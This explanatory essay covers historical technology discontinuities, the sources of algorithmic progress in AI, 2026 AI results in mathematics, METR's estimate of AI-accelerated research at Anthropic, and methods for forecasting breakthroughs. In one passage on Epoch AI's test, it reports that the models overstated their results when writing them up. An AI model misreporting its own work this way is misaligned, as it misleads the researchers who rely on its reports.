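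The researchers started with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend, some of them sent in response to a reward they had offered. For each one they investigated, they chose a measure and looked for historical data. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, they used the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

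They measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed, so that a late catch-up wouldn't count. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight, it is back on trend and the discontinuity is zero.

Gaps in the historical record can make a technology appear to jump far ahead of its trend. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of theirs, but this may only be because AI Impacts had no data on earlier machines. Katja Grace therefore judged whether the data before each jump were regular enough to make it a clear break. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed this test "robust".

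| | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a hundred years or more | Robust jumps of a hundred years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jumps** | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| **Events that caused them** | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| **Trends with at least one** | 20 of 38 (53%) | 15 of 38 (39%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

On average, about 14 percent of a trend's total progress came from the jumps in the last column. There are more jumps than events because one event can break several records. The Empire State Building accounts for four of the 88 jumps, since the group tracked four measures of height.

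The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the superconductor of 1987. Not all of them needed a breakthrough. The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. Its shells rose 25 miles, which put it 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. The gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had thought it worth having.

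### Explosives, telegraphs and aeroplanes

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. The jump in 1945 was about eleven more, which would have taken some 5,500 years at the old pace. A fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years.

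The first nuclear weapons probably brought no remarkable jump in explosive power per dollar in 1945. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from one additional nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 in 1946, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is divided among the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the other costs of making a bomb.

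AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and so find many small ones. The wider results fit this explanation. The 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7.

The size of the telegraph's jump also depends on how it is measured. Before 1858, messages between New York and London took more than a week by ship. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. It failed within weeks, and a better cable followed in 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the two jumps at 2,085 and 1,335 years ahead of trend, but these figures are for a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length. The first cable was so slow that a message of more than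 about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when planes first flew it non-stop, although planes themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing is about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved both speed and range over the next sixteen years without affecting the crossing record. Then, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, and the record reflected all the speed that planes had gained since 1903 at once.

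The jump was large because ships had improved slowly. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots, about 80 knots faster than the best liner. Liners had been gaining a little over 0.2 knots a year, so a gain of 80 knots equaled about 361 years of progress at that rate. Ten years had passed since the last record, so the jump was 351 years ahead of trend, which is the figure AI Impacts reports.

Someone could have predicted the jump by tracking the range of planes, but not by tracking ships alone. The first intercontinental missile produced another jump in the speed record in 1957. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace argues that this jump, equal to hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate, was also predictable once rockets were improving faster than planes.

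Some AI tests can behave the same way. If a test gives credit only for finishing a whole task, years of steady improvement on the separate steps may show up all at once, when a model can finally do the last one.

### Why a third is too high

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these results do not mean that a third of all technologies leap ahead by a century or more. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as an upper bound for similar trends, though a loose one, partly because some records cover only a short period and may have missed jumps. The 32 percent also counts jumps at any point in the history the researchers examined, which for some trends covered thousands of years. The average trend had only about one large robust jump per thousand years.

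Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big (24 percent of the technologies) and guessed that about a third of those, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8 percent), would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large robust jump.

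The guess of a third has some support. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. But the 8 percent isn't a neutral estimate either, because Wikipedia's editors list technologies that became important, and Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles rather than measurements. Sempere also counted technologies, whereas AI Impacts counted trends in single measures. A technology has many measures, and anyone who checks enough of them is likely to find a jump in one.

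### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because no long record exists for ships in general. How far ahead of trend it was depends mainly on which curve is fitted to the earlier data.

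| | Exponential trend | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| **Cargo tonnage** | 416 years | 11 years |
| **Weight** | 407 years | 13 years |

The hyperbola for tonnage is

tonnage = (1 / (*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3)

where *c* and *d* are constants chosen to fit the data. It climbs ever more steeply and reaches infinity in about 1869. A ship launched in 1858 therefore could not be more than 11 years early, because the curve predicted ships of any size by then. This curve also removes all eleven of the jumps that the researchers had found in the tonnage of the warships themselves. Length gives yet another answer. Without the *Great Eastern*, the record for length would have taken 41 years to reach the same point, according to Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

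A forecaster in 1858 had good reason to take the hyperbola seriously, since it fitted two centuries of data. But it predicted infinitely large ships by 1869, and it failed almost immediately. After the *Great Eastern*'s jump of four centuries, no one built a ship with a greater gross tonnage until 1901. The *Great Eastern* took in $120,000 on its first American venture, when its owners had expected $700,000, and was later used to lay the telegraph cable of 1866.

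### Jumps that began a faster trend

Other jumps marked the start of an acceleration. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. The air speed record rose by 16 mph a year until a British jet broke it in 1956, and by 129 mph a year after that.

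Part of the overlap arises because a large enough increase in the rate of progress counts as a jump by itself. The record temperature for superconductors was rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. One year at the new rate equals almost 14 years at the old one, so the first year of the faster trend counts as a jump of about 13 years. Grace also made the count quickly and recommended checking it before relying on it.

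Even so, the count is a reason to be careful with Farmer and Lafond's random-shock model, in which a jump never changes the later rate of progress. They found that rates usually persist for a decade or two. AI Impacts' trends often cover centuries, and sharp changes of pace were fairly common over periods that long, at least among trends chosen for looking jumpy.

### AlexNet and chess programs

AI Impacts examined only two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. One was the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. The best entries mislabelled 28.2 percent of the images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, the neural network whose success led much of the field to take up deep learning, cut this to 16.4 percent.

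That fall of 9.4 points equals almost four years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, or a jump of about three years after subtracting the year that passed. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by the reciprocal. A trend based on two competitions is too short to prove much. Still, AlexNet, one of the most important breakthroughs in AI, was a smaller jump on these measures than the steamship *Oregon*, which crossed the Atlantic ten years ahead of trend in 1884.

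AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the yearly ratings of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, as measured by a Swedish association that plays programs against one another. The ratings rose so regularly that a jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the usual rate, stands out. That jump came partly from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a strong new program.

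Ten years of progress is a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, are only 44 points apart. A sudden jump of that size would equal just over three years of progress at that rate, and AI Impacts would not count it as substantial.

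### How many inventions drove AI's progress

A smooth trend can depend on very few inventions. This dependence is hard to see in test scores, because scores also rise when developers use more computation. Researchers therefore try to measure algorithmic progress separately, by estimating how much improved methods reduce the computation needed to reach the same performance.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance had fallen, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model that related performance to training computation and date. The computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Over the whole period, that made training roughly 22,000 times as efficient.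 But Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, so their model could not show whether the gain came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by swapping newer components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data and other methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

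They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computation. To see why this can happen, suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the LSTM and *C*^(−*b*) for the transformer, where *C* is the computation used and *b* is larger than *a*. The factor by which the transformer saves computation is then proportional to

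*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a*/*b* is three quarters, for example, using 10,000 times as much computation makes the advantage ten times as large.

The table shows the results when Gundlach and colleagues extend their measurements to the amount of computation that notable models used in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
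|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between the size of a model and its training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| **Together** | **About 3,360-fold** | **100%** |

On these figures, one invention from 2017 contributed more than all the others combined, which violates one of the conditions under which inventions average out into a trend. The trend still looked smooth because developers kept using more computation, and each increase made the gain from that invention slightly larger. If this is right, steady algorithmic progress is poor evidence that breakthroughs arrive steadily.

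The main weakness is that the results for 2023 assume the same pattern holds with far more computation than the experiments used. The largest LSTM tested had about 20 million parameters. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the first two innovations in the table still accounted for most of the gain. But the total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and the experiments did not test improvements in training data.

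Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 in combination with public text collections from the same years, scoring the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. In their largest runs, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or 15 over six years, well short of the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate factors.

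This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' result, because Patel and Han's earliest design, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Their comparison therefore starts after the biggest invention, and progress since then looks more like a series of modest improvements, especially in selecting and filtering text. Their models were also small, so a method that helps only at large scale would have made little difference.

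In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now calls almost all of the earlier estimates misleading. They attributed gains to a stream of new algorithms, but those gains may have come from better data and from running a few inventions at larger scale. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate also covers later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which neither experiment tested.

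Outsiders may also miss some inventions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold. Improvements that all developers shared had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation. But the computation needed for a given ability varied by a factor of up to 61 depending on a developer's own methods. If a company with such an advantage suddenly spent as much as its rivals, its next model could look like a jump to everyone else.

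Developers may not recognize the next transformer when they see it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose advantage grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment, and might even make a small model worse. Someone would have to pay for a large training run to find out how much it helps.

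## Whether AI is already making breakthroughs come faster

Mathematicians can recognize a breakthrough more easily than AI developers, because they keep lists of open problems and can check whether a proof settles one. Any effect of AI on the pace of discovery should therefore be easiest to see in mathematics. In 2026, famous problems were solved at a rate human mathematicians had never approached. It is harder to tell whether the same thing is happening in AI research, where testing an idea may take an expensive training run.

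### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that do. A week later, human researchers adapted the model's central technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

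In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids. It is one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of the others. The work took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium problems.

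OpenAI then gave the same model about 4,000 other open problems, and on October 6 it published results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. The results covered 90 of the 500 problems that an AI-made ranking lists as the most important in mathematics. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

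These results were cheap. Each took about three hours of the computing OpenAI sells to ordinary customers, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole exercise cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, so OpenAI could have tried much harder.

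One result concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers, which takes up most of the computing in AI. The number of steps grows as a power of the table's width, and the model lowered the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width of a very large table now multiplies the work by 4.8 instead of 5.2. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all these papers could do new things with them, some of practical value.

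Another October result was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a number *x*. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*, or *x*^0.5. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, with some fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.5, which no one had managed before.

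On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. The proof soon passed a check in Lean, and the Lean version was eventually shortened to 76,000 lines, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* In an account Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and steered the work to the right place to try it, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

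### Counting the famous problems

Because a few spectacular proofs do not establish that discoveries are coming faster, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 were solved in each period. In the six months before December 2026, 32 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

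Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year. The earlier total was at most 31 in 34 years, or less than one a year, so the current pace is about 70 times the old average and 16 times the old record. Ranking problems by mentions can exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because papers keep mentioning a problem for as long as it stays open, and far more papers are published now than in 1992. But this seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the difference.

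The ranking also keeps minor problems from inflating the total. Left to Solve, a website that an 18-year-old student launched in late November, reported 2,616 solved problems within days. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some valid proofs answered wrongly stated questions. Even careful lists include some older results. On a website devoted to Erdős's problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and no one had updated the record.

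Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release. These figures don't support what skeptics have suggested, that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases.

It is less certain that the new pace will last. At least 36 of the top 100 problems have now been solved, counting the four from the best earlier year, so at 64 a year the rest would be solved within a year. Part of the surge may also come from a backlog. When a model first becomes good enough to solve a certain kind of problem, it can solve every such problem on the list within weeks, including some that have been open for a century. Further progress then requires more computing power or a better model. In the terms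 used for technologies, this would look more like a series of jumps than a steady faster trend.

New problems could replace the old ones, but Defector argues that they come mainly from struggling with existing problems, as mathematicians develop a sense of what to ask next. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, made a similar complaint in an open letter. They warned that companies using open problems as tests could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. Many of the October papers are over 100 pages long, and people may need years to absorb them. This will slow further discoveries only if those discoveries still depend on people understanding the papers.

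These results are very strong evidence that AI can find new ideas when the goal is precise, since nobody could have proved the Riemann hypothesis by combining known steps in an obvious way. They are much weaker evidence that AI can create new theories, because people had already posed all the questions.

### From proofs to experiments

OpenAI could afford to fail on more than nine problems out of ten because each failure cost at most about $1,000 and mathematicians or a computer could recognize a success. But an AI developer has to train a large model with a new training method to find out whether it works at full scale. If each run cost $1 million, 4,000 attempts would cost $4 billion. Small experiments are cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues pointed out that they can mislead.

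Defector places the sciences on a scale from deductive fields, such as pure mathematics, to fields where questions are settled by experiment. Physics is somewhere in between. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but failed. AI research is nearer the experimental end, although its experiments run on computers and are much faster than those in biology or medicine.

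Its goal is also less definite than that of a proof. A developer can measure whether a method raises a test score, but must also judge whether the test matters and whether the gain will hold in a larger model. The best evidence on how much AI has sped up this kind of work comes from inside two companies.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

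The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of the company's models rose before and after October 2025. METR included unreleased models and dated each one by the day most employees could use it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders still think an older model is the company's best.

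| | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |

The range in the top row understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the wider range in the second row, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

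The last row is a judgment based partly on non-public evidence. Most, but not all, of the METR team shared it. It covers only well-specified tasks, in which the goal is clear and somebody can grade the result.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the most important. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

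The evidence that could settle this is mostly secret. Anthropic removed material from METR's roughly 100-page report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

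There are still reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's own figures also support the conclusion. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was not yet twofold. According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

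If METR is right, the pace of progress at one leading company has roughly doubled without any publicly known breakthrough. METR found that AI mostly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This is consistent with people doing known kinds of research faster. But because Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, outsiders cannot tell whether the gain came from hundreds of small improvements or from one invention as important as the transformer.

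### What agents do unaided

OpenAI has published figures on how much research its agents complete without help. *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, when the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them in October, up from 23 percent in March.

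An example shows what this could mean for a researcher. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the person has to start again whenever the agent fails. The average time per task is then

0.5 + (1 − *q*) × 3 hours

where *q* is the agent's success rate. At 23 percent this is 2.8 hours, which saves hardly anything. At 46 percent it is 2.1 hours, so the person works about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the success rate has turned a speed-up of 7 percent into one of about 40 percent. The real benefit could be larger, because one person can set many agents to work at once.

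The rise from 23 to 46 percent is hard to interpret because the tasks differed between the two months. It may understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they came to trust them, or overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at. The rates also vary by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

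Completing a three-hour task is quite different from inventing a method. Epoch AI tested invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to come up with something as good as a training method that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, the models would have reached 51.5 and 50.2. Both also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

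Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results measure how well they can reproduce an invention and are weak evidence of whether they could have made it.

This is the most direct evidence that AI is still poor at finding new training methods, but it comes from a single task. Epoch AI also picked a method that had worked. Most new training methods fail, so many human researchers with the same budget and no hints might also have scored near zero. Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to say how far behind the models are.

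The AI-written papers that Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected came from a broader test, which Kirgis and colleagues describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents did all the engineering on two questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published. The test shows that an agent can do the engineering well and still produce research that experts reject, though two case studies cannot establish how often agents fail. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

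### What the doubling implies

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the doubling is more alarming than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a three-step calculation to argue that researchers must have become much more than twice as productive.

1. AI improves through better methods and through more training computation. If only the methods are advancing faster, they have to make up for the part that has not sped up. When methods account for a share *s* of normal progress, doubling the total requires them to advance 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. This is 3 times if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
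2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

Cotra points out that employees' estimate of 12 times is surprisingly close to this. The match may be a coincidence, because the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7, tripling the pace would take only about 5 times as much labour, and if the weight were 0.3, about 39 times as much.

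The calculation bears on the dispute about scarce computation. Under the weak-link formula with ρ at −1, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research on a fixed stock of chips. If methods at Anthropic are advancing 2.5 to 3 times as fast, research there cannot depend that heavily on experiments, unless the company can also run many more of them. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

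Cotra writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But there is only one year of data from one company, and other causes played a large role at the start. That is too little to establish that the feedback loop will keep speeding up rather than die down.

### Whether mathematics is a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains how developments in mathematics did much to change his mind about the pace of AI progress. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano went further in a conversation with Patel that month, putting the chance of superintelligence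 within a year at one in three.

AI's progress in mathematics is a good reason not to treat the models' present weakness at research as permanent. In mid-2025 researchers were complaining about hidden errors in AI's proofs of minor theorems, and less than a year and a half later AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A score of 15 percent on Epoch AI's test could rise just as quickly. But AI's success in mathematics also depended on precise questions and easy, reliable checking. AI research has these advantages only in part, so Patel's dates will hold only if models learn to manage without them or if the measurable part of the work is enough.

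In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes a position between Patel's and the skeptics'. He is very confident that AI will keep making huge improvements in engineering but sees little evidence of paradigm-shifting insights. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough in September to call on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Neither man is a disinterested observer, though a company's investors don't usually welcome calls to slow down.

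The difference between engineering and insight matters most to people who think present methods lack an essential ingredient. None of the published results from 2026 shows an AI system finding a new paradigm for AI. Faster engineering could still lead to one sooner, because somebody has to program and test each candidate. Suppose researchers test 20 unusual ideas a year and each has a 1 percent chance of being the right one. The average wait is then 1 / (20 × 0.01), or five years. If AI lets them test 60 a year, the wait falls to about 1.7 years. If the 40 extra ideas are only half as promising, because people tried the best ones first, the wait is 2.5 years. Faster testing makes no difference if nobody has yet thought of anything close to the right idea.

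## How to give an unforeseen breakthrough a probability

A forecaster who knows how many ideas researchers test each year and how likely each is to be right can easily calculate the average wait for a discovery. For a breakthrough that nobody foresees, the forecaster knows neither number, but can still estimate the probability from how often breakthroughs have happened, how long people have already waited, or how often arguments against such events turn out to be wrong. The forecaster can also set aside some probability for whatever nobody has thought of.

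### A constant hazard rate

The simplest method uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* stays the same, the chance that the event happens within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*ht*)

If the chance of a breakthrough is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 percent. At 4 percent a year, it is about 33 percent, which is less than double because a second breakthrough in the same decade does not add to the chance of having at least one.

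The rate usually comes from past cases. The 2025 essay *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* assumes that a breakthrough as important as the transformer arrives on average once every ten years, a rate of 10 percent a year. The rate for accelerations should be lower, because a breakthrough may not change the pace of later progress. If one in five breakthroughs starts a lasting faster trend, the rate is 2 percent a year, and if two in five do, 4 percent. Nobody knows the share for AI, and AI Impacts' count of sharp changes of pace probably overstates how common they are.

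The formula also treats breakthroughs as independent, which can greatly distort the result. The same essay considers how likely it was in 2025 that AI would make five years of progress within six months. It counts the transformer as about one year of progress, so five breakthroughs of that size would have had to arrive in half a year. If they were independent, the chance would be about one in 400 million. The essay instead puts it at under 2 percent, raised to about 3 percent to allow for unknown unknowns, mainly because a sudden advance in programming could automate AI research, and several more breakthroughs might then follow quickly. The 3 percent is a guess, but it is a far better guide than a precise calculation that falsely assumes independence.

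If the rate changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces *ht*. Five years at 2 percent followed by five at 6 percent add up to 0.4, so the ten-year chance is again 33 percent. But the formula can't determine whether breakthroughs will come faster. Forecasters assume an answer when they choose the rates, even if they keep the rate constant.

Each year without the event is also evidence about its rate. Suppose annual rates of 1 percent and 7 percent seem equally likely, giving an average of 4 percent. A decade without the event is much more likely at the lower rate, so after one the average should fall to about 3.1 percent.

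### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for learning from trials when nothing else is known. He imagined somebody who knew only that the sun had risen on every day so far, and who wanted the probability that it would rise tomorrow. Laplace treated every value of the unknown daily chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

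(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If all *n* trials have failed, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI became a field of research in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of its aims ever since. If each year counts as a trial, 70 have failed, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 percent.

But a trial could just as well be a fixed amount of research. Suppose that research effort doubles every decade. The seven decades since 1956 then contributed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units, a total of 127. The next decade will contribute 128, about as much as the past 70 years combined. So if we divide the past research into 70 trials, the next decade will contain about 70 more.

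| What counts as one trial | Failed trials so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 10/81, or 12% |
| A fixed amount of research | 70 | 70 | 70/141, or 50% |
| A doubling of all research so far | 7 | 1 | 1/9, or 11% |

Every row uses the same history, so the conclusion depends on the choice of trial. The middle row makes sense if a year of one person's work is as likely to produce AGI in 2030 as it was in 1960. The bottom row fits better with Bloom and colleagues' finding that further advances take more and more research.

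For this reason, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, prefers to count percentage increases in total research as trials. When Davidson used Laplace's rule to estimate the probability of AGI by 2036, changing the definition of a trial moved the estimate from 14 to 71 percent.

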